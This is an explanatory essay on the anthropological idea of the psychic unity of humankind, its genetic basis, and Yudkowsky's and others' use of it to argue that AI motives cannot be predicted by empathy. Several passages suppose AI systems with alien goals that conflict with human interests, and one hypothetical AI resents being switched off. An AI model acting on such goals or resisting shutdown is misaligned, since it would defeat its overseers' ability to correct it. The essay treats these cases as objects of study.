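# The psychic unity of humankind as a premise in AI risk arguments

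## What is the psychic unity of humankind?

The psychic unity of humankind is the claim that all human beings share the same basic mental make-up despite their cultural and individual differences. "Psychic" here is an old word for "mental". A Peruvian farmer and a Norwegian accountant hold different beliefs and want different things from life, but on this view they have the same kind of mind. The phrase comes from nineteenth-century German anthropology. Anthropologists today generally accept the idea but build little theory on it, according to *Psychic unity of mankind*, a short glossary entry from Lancaster University. Around 1990 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology (the study of the mind as a product of natural selection), gave the phrase a much more definite meaning, which early writers on AI risk adopted.

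### History of the phrase

In the 1850s many anthropologists held that the human races were separate species, a doctrine known as polygenism. Some American scientists used it to defend slavery. Theodor Waitz, a philosopher and psychologist in Marburg, set out to refute it in the first volume of his survey of the world's "primitive" peoples, published in 1859. According to Martinelli's *Defining human sciences* (2017), Waitz thought that physical measurements could never settle the question, because being human is primarily a matter of having a certain kind of mental life, and only secondarily a certain kind of body. Humankind could therefore be psychologically one even if people did not all descend from a single pair of ancestors. If the races were different species, Waitz wrote, the "higher" ones could use the others like domestic animals. Eric Burton (2018) argues, however, that Waitz's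 own division of peoples into primitive and civilised reintroduced the kind of ranking he was attacking.

Adolf Bastian, the first director of Berlin's ethnological museum, proposed that all humans inherit a common stock of "elementary ideas", which geography and history shape into the "folk ideas" of a particular people. When distant societies had similar myths or institutions, he attributed the similarity mainly to this shared mind and much less to borrowing.

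Bastian needed something like psychic unity for his science to exist. If other peoples were a different order of being, comparing their customs with European ones would be no better than comparing humans with monkeys. *Why Were the First Anthropologists Creationists?* (Marks, 2010) says the comparison required people to be "more like one another than like any other kind of animal". Ernst Haeckel, the leading German Darwinian, denied this. He sorted humanity into twelve species and held that the humans he ranked lowest were mentally closer to animals than to those he ranked highest. Marks offers the interpretation that Bastian and his allies rejected evolution partly because Haeckel's was the version available to them. The modern case for psychic unity, however, rests on evolutionary theory.

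Franz Boas, who had worked under Bastian in Berlin, carried the idea to the United States. He argued that European observers kept mistaking differences of circumstance for differences of mind. When travellers reported that "savages" could not control their impulses, Boas answered with the case of an Inuit community close to starvation that would not hunt the seals basking on the ice because a religious rule forbade it. He thought slight average differences between populations in inherited mental traits were probable but unproven, and he saw no fundamental ones.

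*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) is a long polemic about what later social scientists made of this. In Tooby and Cosmides's account, those social scientists reasoned that infants are the same everywhere, while adults differ enormously from one society to the next. Since a constant cannot explain a variable, they concluded that whatever organises the adult mind must come from culture. Human nature, on this view, is only a "capacity for culture", a general ability to learn any content equally well. Tooby and Cosmides quote the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who in 1973 compared the mind to a computer that gets its programs from the surrounding culture. Their account is an opponent's, and they admit that it flattens real differences among hundreds of scholars. Geertz himself dismissed the "blank slate" as a view that nobody serious held.

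Tooby and Cosmides accepted the premise about infants but rejected most of the rest. They argued that a mind with only general-purpose learning could not learn a language, read an emotion in a face or choose a mate, because each task needs machinery suited to it. They compared the mind to a computer program with hundreds or thousands of specialised subroutines, each solving a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly.

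The phrase stayed the same, but its meaning nearly reversed. On the older view, people are alike at birth because so little is built in, whereas on the newer view they are alike because a great deal is built in and it is the same in everybody. (Bastian, who believed in inherited ideas, is closer here to Tooby and Cosmides than to Geertz.) The newer view implies that people can predict one another much better. If two strangers share hundreds of specialised mechanisms, each knows a lot about what the other will fear or resent before either has spoken, but each would know very little if they shared only an ability to learn.

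### Genes, adaptations and recombination

The argument for the newer view comes from genetics. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries instructions for making a protein, or for controlling when and where cells make one. Each gene has its place on a chromosome, and alleles are the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy that place. Every human has the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Some people carry an allele of one of these genes that causes sickle-cell disease when inherited from both parents and protects against malaria when inherited from only one. When biologists speak of genetic differences between people, they mostly mean differences in alleles.

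An adaptation is a trait that spread through a species because it helped its bearers, or their relatives, to reproduce. Suppose a chance mutation gives one animal a slightly more sensitive retina. It sees predators sooner and leaves more offspring, who inherit the retina and the same advantage. After enough generations, every member of the species has it. Many traits are not adaptations. For example, bone is rigid because rigidity was useful, but its whiteness is a by-product.

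A complex adaptation is an evolved trait that depends on many genes and whose parts work only together. The eye is the standard example, since a lens is of little use without a retina. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives another example, the human female reproductive system. The uterus, the fallopian tubes, hormone receptors in the brain and the system for producing milk depend on the coordinated action of thousands of genes. By contrast, a single genetic change can give adults the ability to digest milk, so some people can have this ability and others lack it without anything else going wrong.

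Sexual recombination reshuffles both parents' genes in each offspring. A human child receives a random half of each parent's genes, which breaks up combinations that worked well in the parents. Tooby and Cosmides's central argument is that a complex adaptation can survive this reshuffling only if practically everyone carries the genes for it.

A trait can be inherited without being heritable. Heritability measures how much of the variation among people in a population goes with genetic differences between them. Human DNA specifies two legs, yet the heritability of leg number is about zero, because people are not born with different numbers of legs. A study showing that a personality trait is highly heritable therefore does not by itself count against a universal human design, since such studies measure variation around the design. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a mechanism for aggression that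 everyone has, with a threshold that differs from person to person for genetic reasons. Having a low threshold would be heritable, but having the mechanism would not.

### Innate and manifest psychology

A universal design has to be reconciled with the fact that people behave differently. Tooby and Cosmides do this by separating innate psychology (the evolved mechanisms and the developmental programs that build them) from manifest psychology (the thoughts, feelings and conduct that those mechanisms produce in particular circumstances). They model this on the distinction in genetics between genotype, the inherited basis of a trait, and phenotype, its visible expression. They claim universality only for innate psychology. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book as the polemic against the social sciences, Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992) say outright that they do not expect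 "expressed cultural behaviors" to be universal.

Tooby and Cosmides use sexual jealousy as an example. They describe a hypothetical mechanism, present in every human being, that responds to signs of a partner's infidelity with a coordinated set of thoughts, bodily reactions and actions, together with the feeling people call jealousy. The mechanism would stay inactive in a person who had never met such signs. That person would never have felt jealous but would still have the mechanism, much as people have a spleen they never notice. Tooby and Cosmides thought the evidence for this mechanism was strong.

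The same mechanism can also produce lasting differences that look like differences of character but do not require a different innate psychology. A woman who knows that her husband is having an affair may be jealous for as long as it lasts, while her neighbour with a faithful husband is not. A man who believes his wife could easily find a better partner might react to slighter evidence of infidelity than other men would.

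This changes what counts as evidence. In 1895 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that sexual jealousy must be a product of society, because history showed that it was entirely absent in some places. Even if the historical claim were right, it would not rule out a mechanism that can lie dormant. This may make the theory too hard to refute, since a dormant mechanism and a missing one look alike from outside. Tooby and Cosmides offer a partial test: the differences between people should track their circumstances in a way that would have been useful to their ancestors. If jealousy came and went with no relation to signs of infidelity, that would count against the hypothesis.

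To predict what another person will do, one has to know their situation and what their life has been like so far, not only that they have the same mental mechanisms.

### Strong universality and relative similarity

Two different claims tend to travel under the name of psychic unity, and arguments about AI have leaned on both.

Tooby and Cosmides's version of psychic unity is strong universality, the claim that every normal human of a given sex and age has the same complex psychological adaptations, with differences only in degree. They word it more cautiously, writing that each person should be nearly the same as any other of that sex and age in "overall potential functional architecture".

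The claim allows for much variety. Tastes, talents, memory, verbal skill and the threshold for anger can all differ in degree, just as stomachs share a basic design but differ in size and acidity. Men and women can differ in kind, and so can infants and adults. Tooby and Cosmides point out that nearly all the genes involved in these differences are present in everyone, but different sets are active. In humans, a single gene on the Y chromosome starts male development. Simple traits that depend on one or very few genes can be present in some people and absent in others. Mutations can also damage a mechanism, which is why the definition needs the word "normal".

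Strong universality rules out complex mental mechanisms built from sets of genes that only some people have. No nation, family or personality type should have a separately evolved mental design, and no minority should have an intricate emotion that everyone else lacks the mechanisms to feel.

The word "potential" in their formula still allows adults to differ in the mechanisms they develop. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that everyone might carry the genes for two alternative strategies, with an early experience or a single gene determining which one develops. They expected genetic switches of this kind to be rare in human personality but did not exclude them. If any exist, two adults could share every relevant gene except the switch and still have different working mechanisms. That difference matters more to someone trying to predict a neighbour's behaviour than to a geneticist.

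Relative similarity is the weaker claim that any two humans are far more alike than a human and an AI in the respects that matter for prediction. Bastian's working assumption was also a comparison, but with animals instead of machines. Relative similarity can be true even if strong universality is false. Suppose one person in fifty lacked some complex mechanism altogether, for ordinary genetic reasons. Strong universality would then be false as stated, but those people might still resemble everyone else far more closely than any machine does.

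Strong universality also does not establish relative similarity by itself, because it describes only humans. A contrast with AI requires the further premise that the AI lacks both the machinery humans share and anything that does the same job, and no fact about human genes can establish that premise. The anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known society lends some support to both claims. A finding that two cultures reason differently, however, counts against strong universality only if the difference lies in the innate mechanisms, and against relative similarity only if the gap between the cultures is comparable to the gap between people and machines.

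### From human nature to AI

Tooby and Cosmides's 1990 paper mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, as evidence that tasks which feel effortless, such as moving a few blocks around, take very complicated procedures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to argue at length that advanced AI could be dangerous, applied their account of human nature to predicting AI. People commonly predict each other by asking what they themselves would do, and shared mental machinery would explain why that often works. It works much less well across species. Cosmides and colleagues observe that a coyote may run from a rattlesnake that another rattlesnake would try to mate with, because coyotes and rattlesnakes have differently designed minds. Those two species at least share ancestors and a history of natural selection. An AI is engineered, and Yudkowsky concluded that a person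 who asks "what would I do in its place?" has no good reason to trust the answer.

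## How did the argument go from human unity to unpredictable AI?

Yudkowsky put the argument together between 2001 and 2008, in four texts with different purposes. At first he used it to show that a benevolent AI was possible. By 2006 he was using it to warn that people would trust an AI too soon.

### From the punched AI to the bug-eyed monster

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human who is punched feels a rush of adrenaline, makes a fist and probably hits back before thinking about it. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To reason its way to hitting back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker was aiming at the AI as a whole and not at a part such as its memory chips, and that people hit less often when they expect to be hit in return. Humans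 skip this reasoning because they have an instinct for retaliation. Yudkowsky classed that instinct as a complex adaptation and wrote that such instincts do not appear spontaneously in source code.

Yudkowsky argued the same way about selfishness. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures have goals that centre on themselves. An AI would have such goals only if something put them there. He took this as good news and called it the foundation stone of Friendly AI, because a programmer would have no selfishness to suppress. He was answering the fear, familiar from films, that enslaved machines would grow resentful and rebel.

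He attributed the fear to automatic assumptions that humans evolved to make about other minds. These assumptions are accurate only for human minds. But human ancestors never met any other intelligent beings, so the instincts have no "built-in delimiters" to switch them off when the mind is of another kind. Expecting something nonhuman to have human properties is usually called anthropomorphism.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to have read a lot of human writing. In a footnote, he considered a fairly stupid AI that retrieves "punch back" from its memories of human literature, and added that the same AI might instead burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. He meant this as a malfunction. Today's language models learn mostly from human writing, so the footnote matters more now than it did in 2001.

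Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave the argument its biological basis. Citing Tooby and Cosmides, he wrote that complex adaptations are "usually, and necessarily, universal within a species", and illustrated this with a toy calculation about an eye. He advised AI researchers to try to explain what separates a human from an amoeba, and not to be distracted by what makes one human slightly smarter than another. He also advised them not to treat humans as typical minds, because evolution fitted the human mind to hunter-gatherer life and slow neurons, and could add a new part only if that part was useful at once. A human designer, by contrast, can plan ahead and change many parts together.

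One detail in the 2002 paper suggests that AI could resemble human minds in some ways. Yudkowsky thought that earlier AI projects had failed partly because their designers left out parts of the human mind that looked like quirks of the species. His example was the brain tissue that recognises faces. An early AI would seem to have no use for it, yet evidence from brain damage suggested that the same tissue handles other kinds of fine visual expertise. If some human mental machinery is necessary for any general intelligence, a working AI will have a counterpart to it and will be less alien to that extent.

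Yudkowsky (2006) connected psychic unity to the unpredictability of AI in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Oxford University Press published in 2008. The chapter opens with the claim that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Psychic unity is a large part of his explanation for this mistake.

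Yudkowsky's best-known example is the old science fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. He doubted that the artists had reasoned about what insects find attractive. An artist found the woman attractive, experienced this as a plain fact about her, and so never asked whether the alien would too. If someone objects, the artist may reply that an advanced alien would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like anything else. Someone who catches the mistake about the alien's tastes may therefore still repeat it about what the alien would want its tastes to be.

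Yudkowsky made the biological claim most sweepingly in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, a blog post published in June 2008. In 2002 he had qualified the claim with "usually", but now he wrote that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species are "necessarily universal". He allowed a single exception, for emotional differences between men and women where selection had pushed the two sexes in opposite directions. He considered whether one gene might switch between two complex designs, but dismissed the idea, arguing that the better design would win. Tooby and Cosmides had been more cautious and left room for such switches. Yudkowsky ended by calling humans "very nearly clones". One early commenter replied that people might be virtually alike compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously by the standards of ordinary life.

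### The argument in six steps

None of these texts sets out the whole argument in order. Put together, they give the following:

1. A complex adaptation can evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if practically every member carries the genes for it.
2. Human emotions, motives and ways of thinking are complex adaptations, so all humans run the same mental machinery.
3. The only intelligent beings that human ancestors had to predict were other humans, and they evolved to do it by putting themselves in the other person's place.
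4. This method works because the person making the prediction resembles the person it is about.
5. An AI need not share the machinery.
6. What people find when they consult themselves is therefore no evidence about what an AI will do.

Steps 1 and 2 are the claim of strong universality, in Yudkowsky's stricter wording. Steps 3 and 4 are a theory of empathic prediction, in which people predict another mind by imagining themselves in its place and noticing how they would respond. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter gives an evolutionary rationale for this theory but cites no study showing that people predict one another this way.

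For step 5 he relied on the idea of mind design space, the set of all possible minds, in which humans occupy a tiny region. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, another of his June 2008 posts, connects this idea to psychic unity by arguing that humans form a natural class because they all share one brain architecture. The term "AIs" covers all other possible minds, and two of them might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He therefore called it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do.

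The conclusion in step 6 is narrower than "AI is unpredictable". Yudkowsky compared the problem to building bridges. An engineer chooses a design whose strength can be calculated and adds a safety margin, and does not have to predict whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry a 30-ton vehicle. Similarly, people routinely write programs whose behaviour they understand, even though it is a theorem of computer science that nobody can say in general what an arbitrary program will do. Yudkowsky worried about a team that piles up algorithms until something works, has no deep understanding of the result, and believes that it will be friendly because they predict its behaviour by empathy.

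### Two jobs for one premise

The argument uses psychic unity to explain why people succeed in predicting each other and, through different steps, to discredit the intuition that an AI will have human motives.

Step 4 is essential to explaining why humans succeed in predicting each other. Steps 1 and 2 matter only as a source of the likeness that step 4 requires, and that likeness could have other sources. Two sisters, for example, may predict each other because they grew up in the same house. The genetics gives a reason to expect likeness even between complete strangers, though it does not have to be total. If strangers shared most but not all of their machinery, empathic prediction would still work most of the time. A bigger threat to this part of the argument would be evidence that people mostly predict each other in some other way, such as from what they have learned about how people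 behave, because their success would then depend much less on having the same minds.

Discrediting an intuition is a different kind of task, and here step 3 carries most of the weight. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let R be the hypothesis that a certain AI would resent being switched off, and let F be a person's strong feeling that it would. F is evidence for R only if

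P(F | R) > P(F | not R),

where P(F | R) is the probability of having the feeling if the AI really would be resentful. Suppose the human brain produces the feeling about anything it takes for a mind, regardless of what is inside. The two probabilities are then equal, and the feeling should leave the person's odds on R exactly where they were.

This reasoning doesn't depend on step 1 or step 2. It would also apply to a species whose members differed wildly, as long as each member judged strange minds by its own. So rejecting the claim about genes is not enough to defend the intuition about AI.

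Universality helps explain why the mistake is hard to notice. Nobody has ever met an intelligent adult from a society without anger, so nobody is in the habit of asking whether a given mind has it. If a sizeable minority of humans lacked the machinery for anger, the rest might have learned to check. In a talk, also from 2006, Yudkowsky illustrated this with the thunder god Thor. An angry god seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, although a mind capable of anger is far more complicated. People overlook that complexity because their own minds contain the same machinery.

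An argument that leaves the probability of R unchanged also doesn't show that R is false. To argue that an AI will probably lack human motives, Yudkowsky needed a reason to think them improbable from the start. He used the one about pizzas and palm trees, that intricate machinery does not arise unless something builds it. This borrows Tooby and Cosmides's view that adaptations are intricate machinery, but not their claim that everybody has the same ones. Yudkowsky's reason fails if the process of making an AI builds something like human motives, and training on human text is the most obvious way that might happen.

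An AI could also behave like a human for different reasons. Yudkowsky granted in 2001 that an AI might retaliate because it had calculated that retaliation would serve its goals. Someone who expected the AI to retaliate out of anger would then be right that it would retaliate, but probably wrong about when it would stop.

### God and the computer called Uncomp

Step 3 implies that people will treat a mind as humanlike even when they know that it is not. In 2006 Yudkowsky cited a psychology experiment to support this. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, had studied how university students think about God. They played the students eight short recorded stories. In one, a boy in a river catches his leg between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but soon pushes one of the rocks away. After each story the students had to say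 whether it had included certain pieces of information. Of the 66 items, 44 concerned plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. The other 22 implied that God had some human limitation, for instance that God had finished answering the first prayer before helping the boy. None of these 22 was in the stories.

On a questionnaire, nearly all the students said that God can do many things at once, and none said that God is in one place at a time. But when tested on their memory of the stories, they answered 86.2% of the plain items correctly and only 38.8% of the items about God. On most of the items about God, they remembered a humanlike limitation that was not in the stories.

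Barrett and Keil then replaced God with Uncomp, a fictional supercomputer of the year 4093. Uncomp consists of pairs of microscopic disks that cover the earth's entire surface. It has no central processor, never moves, and can do many things in many places at once. Fifteen students heard this description twice and took a quiz on it, and fourteen made no mistakes. The students then got 81.5% of the plain items right and 49.1% of the items about Uncomp. Some remembered Uncomp moving. Yudkowsky concluded that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as humanlike, though not quite as humanlike as they picture God.

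Fifteen students are a small sample for that conclusion, and their score for Uncomp is hard to interpret. Barrett and Keil noted that students who had no usable concept of the main character, or who found the stories completely ambiguous, would score about 50%. The score for God was significantly below that level, but the score for Uncomp was almost exactly at it, which fits confusion nearly as well as it fits a humanlike picture. Barrett and Keil suggested that the concept of Uncomp may have been too new and complicated for the students to apply, and that in this case people may fall back on a human model because it is easier.

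Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argues that the wording of the stories accounts for much of the result. Saying that God helped "before long", *although* he was busy elsewhere, only makes sense if being busy elsewhere is an obstacle, so readers can draw that inference simply from knowing English. Westh also questions the comparison between God and Uncomp. The Uncomp group had just studied a description of a non-human agent, so the fair comparison is with another of Barrett and Keil's groups, which had answered questions about God's nature before hearing the stories. As a proportion of accuracy on plain facts, that group scored about 55% and the Uncomp group about 60%, which nearly eliminates the difference Yudkowsky mentioned between God and the AI.

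A more important limitation for the argument about AI is that the items dealt with location, the senses and attention. Westh points out that only about half of these properties have to do with minds at all, since a stone is also in one place. No item tested whether students credited Uncomp with human motives, and the description had in any case given Uncomp a program for emotions. The experiment therefore offers some support for the view that people use a human model without noticing, but it does not show that they assume an AI will want what they want.

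A second study in the same paper, which Yudkowsky's chapter leaves out, is more encouraging. In it, 81 students read the stories at their own pace with the text in front of them. Barrett and Keil asked one group to think of God as "radically different from a human", but this group made as many anthropomorphic errors as students who got no such instruction. Another group read about three invented beings from another dimension, called Mog, Beebo and Swek, and could consult a description of each one's powers at any time. This group's adjusted score was 92.5%, and the anthropomorphism almost vanished. Knowing in the abstract that a mind is alien apparently helped very little compared with having a specific account of how it works. However, the students also had no old habits of thought about the invented beings to overcome. The result fits Yudkowsky's 2001 observation that almost everyone agrees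 in the abstract that AIs will be alien but is shocked by any particular instance of it.

### Einstein and the village idiot

Yudkowsky also used psychic unity to argue about how capable an AI could become. If complex adaptations are universal, he wrote in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, then Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot, unless a mutation had disabled some part of the latter's brain. Einstein could not have had a new kind of brain, but he might have had a dozen fairly common genetic variants that happened to work well together, and he would have passed on half of them, on average, to each child.

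In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI. He wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. People who hear the word "intelligence" think of the differences between humans, which he compared to differences of a few millimetres among giants. They imagine a superintelligent AI as a brilliant professor with poor social skills, and so underestimate it. One reader of the 2008 post inferred that an AI would spend little time, if any, at a level between the village idiot and Einstein.

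Unlike the attack on anthropomorphism, this use of the premise depends on steps 1 and 2. So, to some extent, does coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to give an AI the goals that humanity would agree on if it knew more. But a shared design does not imply similar performance. Two people with the same kinds of brain parts can differ so much that one works out general relativity and the other cannot follow it. Whether that gap counts as a dot depends on whether one is measuring the design or what people achieve with it. The example may strengthen Yudkowsky's warning, because it suggests that small changes to a mind can have very large effects.

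### Later versions

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the case in terms of distance between minds. He compared Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, with Benny Hill, the English television comedian. Their personalities seem vastly different, he argued, only because people judge difference by the range they see among humans. In the space of all possible minds, the two are close together. An observer who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose. Bostrom used the comparison to introduce his claim that intelligence and motivation can vary independently, so a very intelligent AI need not have goals that any human would recognise.

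The example does not rely on recombination or the universality of adaptations. It requires only relative similarity, so it is harder to refute than the 2008 version. It is also less informative about prediction, because people whose brains look the same can still fail to predict each other, as Arendt might have failed to predict Hill.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025, in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* keeps the third and fourth steps and treats similarity as a matter of degree. They write that putting oneself in someone's shoes works better when the shoes are similar to one's own. They add that people have often assumed another person would do as they would, and that some have died from this mistake. That concession would fit poorly with "very nearly clones",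 but it barely weakens the argument, since a method that sometimes fails between humans should fail more often with something less like them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject anthropomorphic arguments even when they like the conclusion. For example, they do not accept that AIs will turn on humanity out of anger at having worked without pay. They also describe an opposite error, "mechanomorphism", which is assuming that a machine must behave like a stereotypical machine. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no computer would ever beat him, because he believed that winning took imagination. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, which had no passion for chess and searched through enormous numbers of positions to find moves that looked inspired. A human player who lost all desire to win would play much worse, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without ever having that desire.

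Yudkowsky and Soares have not given up perspective-taking altogether. In a companion page, *Taking the AI's Perspective*, they discuss the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who hoped that AIs that cared about finding simple explanations would bring about a marvellous future. They guess that Schmidhuber never asked how he would get as many simple explanations as possible, with the fewest resources, if he cared about nothing else. To answer that question, a person must still imagine being the AI, but without their own human wants. The person assumes that the AI is competent at getting what it wants, but no longer that it is kind, proud or easily bored. On this view, step 6 is too strong, because imagining oneself in the AI's place may still help predict which means serve a given goal, even if it is useless for guessing the goal.

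### Tooby's own view of AI

John Tooby, whose work with Cosmides supplied the first two steps, wrote about AI when the website Edge asked a large group of thinkers about machines that think. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) agreed with Yudkowsky about how alien artificial minds could be. He wrote that evolution has tried only a tiny and peculiar subset of all possible programs, and that there is no limit to how strange the thinking of engineered intelligences could become. He also agreed about anthropomorphism, writing that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AIs because their own ancestors had to survive such dramas.

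Tooby nevertheless drew a mostly reassuring conclusion. He described animals as motivated intelligences capable of taking action. The AIs of 2015 had at most trivial motivations, uninformed by any comprehensive picture of the world, and could do only a few things, such as run a refinery or turn off a furnace. He compared them to Buddhas, contemplating without desire, and said it would be "insane" to give them desires and the power to act on those desires. He saw the danger in humans whose evolved programs for dominance had been triggered and who were using ever better technology, including computers, to win their conflicts.

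Tooby could accept all six steps and still disagree with Yudkowsky about the risk, because the steps support only the conclusion that people should not expect human motives in an AI. They leave open whether it will have strong motives of some other kind. In 2001 Yudkowsky himself had found the absence of human motives reassuring. To conclude that an alien mind would be dangerous, he needed the further premises that someone would build an AI that pursues goals in the world, and that those goals would conflict with human interests. The first premise no longer needs much argument, since AI companies now sell agents that work towards a goal for hours with little supervision. Tooby's description of AI as passive is therefore out of date, though his worry about the people who use it still applies.

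## Why would sexual reproduction make complex adaptations universal?

Step 1 of the argument, that complex adaptations are universal, rests on a calculation from population genetics. When each of many genes is missing from part of the population, hardly anyone has them all.

### The chance of having every part

Suppose an adaptation needs n genes, and a fraction p of the population carries each of them. If carrying one gene makes a person no more likely to carry another, the share of the population with the whole adaptation is

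pⁿ.

The chance that one individual carries all n genes an adaptation needs shrinks quickly as n grows. Yudkowsky (2006) gives an example with ten genes, each carried by half the population, where the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, he uses six genes, each carried by 10% of the population, and the chance is one in a million.

The formula holds only if the genes are independent, and sexual reproduction makes them independent. If a woman has one copy of each of the ten genes, on ten different chromosomes, and her partner has none of them, each child has an even chance of getting each gene, so only one child in 1,024 would inherit all ten. If she could clone herself, every child would have all ten. Genes close together on one chromosome stay together for longer, but paired chromosomes swap segments when the body makes eggs or sperm, and over many generations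 this separates neighbouring genes too. Tooby and Cosmides accept that chance or selection may briefly hold a few cooperating genes together. They knew of no case in humans where a hundred had joined into one unit, although some other species have blocks of genes that are inherited together, known as supergenes.

Yudkowsky's chapter describes the 50% both as each gene's frequency in the gene pool and as the share of organisms that have it, but the figure of 1 in 1,024 is correct only for the share of organisms. The two differ in humans because a person has two copies of nearly every gene. If an allele makes up half of all the copies in the population, a quarter of people will have no copy of it and three quarters will have at least one. If one copy is enough for each part to work, the share of people with all ten parts is 0.75¹⁰, about 5.6%, or one in eighteen. If every part needs two copies,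 the share is 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million.

If an organ needed ten genes, each present in 75% of people, about one person in eighteen would have the whole set. That is a substantial share, but ten genes are very few for an organ, and Tooby and Cosmides had hundreds or thousands in mind. With a hundred genes at the same frequency, fewer than one person in a trillion would have the whole set. For half the population to have a complete set of ten genes, about 93% of people must carry each one. The figure rises to 99.3% for a hundred genes and 99.93% for a thousand.

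### Building an adaptation one gene at a time

These figures describe a population at a single moment. A rare adaptation might still spread if it was useful enough to the few individuals that had it, so the argument also needs a reason why its genes would not become more common.

In Yudkowsky's six-gene example, someone who has one of the genes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having the other five. Even if the complete adaptation doubled its owner's number of children, each gene would raise its carriers' average by only 0.001%, because nearly all of them would lack the full set.

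The general rule is easiest to see with two genes. Let gene B give an advantage s to people who also have gene A, and no advantage to anyone else. If a fraction p of the population has A, the average advantage of B is

s × p.

In his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky considers a gene B that increases offspring by 5%, but only in carriers of gene A, who make up 1% of the population. B's average advantage is therefore 0.05%. Even a useful new mutation usually disappears, because its first few carriers may happen not to pass it on. The chance that it eventually spreads to everyone is roughly twice its average advantage, or 0.1% for B. If everyone already had A, the chance would be 10%.

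On this account, a complex adaptation evolves one gene at a time. The first gene, A, has to be useful by itself to spread. In a population of a million, a gene with a 1% advantage takes about 2,763 generations to reach everyone, or nearly 70,000 years at 25 years per generation. Once A is reliably present, a second gene, B, that depends on it can spread. Later, a new version of A may appear that works better than the old one, but only when B is present. From then on, each gene needs the other. Natural selection can therefore produce a system whose parts are useless separately without producing them all at once.

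It also explains why old genes hardly change. Once many other genes depend on a gene, almost any mutation in it does damage. Yudkowsky's example is the homeotic genes, which determine the layout of an embryo's body by controlling when many other genes become active. A mutation in one of them can produce an otherwise normal fruit fly embryo with no head. Many of these genes are the same in flies and humans.

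### Tim Tyler's objection

In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that A must become "nearly universal" before selection favours B to any substantial degree. Tim Tyler replied in a comment that this was wrong. If 20% of the population has A, B still has a fifth of its full advantage, which may be plenty, provided B does no harm in people who lack A.

Whether a gene's advantage is large enough for selection to spread it depends on genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is that comes from luck in who has children. A population of N people has 2N copies of each gene, and a new mutation with no effect has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually replacing the others. As a rule of thumb, selection has little influence on a gene whose advantage is smaller than 1/(2N). Geneticists often use 10,000 for N when they model the human past, which gives a threshold of 0.005%. This N is much lower than the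 number of people alive at most times because periods when few people were breeding count heavily.

Suppose gene B gives a 1% advantage to someone who has all the partner genes it needs. The table shows B's average advantage when it needs several partner genes, each carried by 20% of the population.

| Partner genes that B needs | Share of people who have them all | Average advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
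| 1 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.0016% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 0.00032% |

With one partner, B is forty times above the threshold, so Tyler was right about pairs. With four partners, B is below the threshold, and with five it fares almost the same as a gene that does nothing. The objection therefore fails for the many-part systems Yudkowsky was writing about.

The exact crossing point is not very important, since it depends on the size of the population. For N = 1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky used for hunter-gatherer times, B would drop below the threshold only at seven partners. Tyler's proviso about harm matters more. A part that does nothing useful usually does some harm, if only by using up materials. If B reduces the number of offspring by 0.1% in people who lack the full set, it still produces an average net gain of 0.12% with one partner. With two,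 it produces a net loss of about 0.06%, and selection removes it however large the population is.

Even when Tyler is right about the spread of B, the two genes do not stay at 20%. As B becomes more common, A becomes more useful too, and unless something else holds them back, both keep spreading until everyone has them. This can take a very long time. If A did stay at 20%, a gene with an average advantage of 0.2% would need about 9,200 generations, or more than 200,000 years, to spread through 10,000 people. At any given time, a species could therefore have some adaptations of two or three genes that only part of the population has. Yudkowsky's "nearly universal" was too strong for those. In his own 2007 calculation, he had already treated B's average advantage as proportional to the share of people who have A.

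### Switches and cues

Members of one species can nevertheless have very different designs, as males and females do. Tooby and Cosmides explain how by distinguishing four kinds of variation in a car engine. Changing the colour of the radiator hose is superficial variation, because the engine runs as before. In limited functional variation, one part works slightly better or worse, but within what the other parts can tolerate. Natural selection mostly works with changes of this size. A drastic change to one part alone is disruptive variation, which stops the engine. In radical but coordinated variation, whole sets of parts change together, as they do between two models of car. An engineer can make all those changes at once, but random mutation practically never does.

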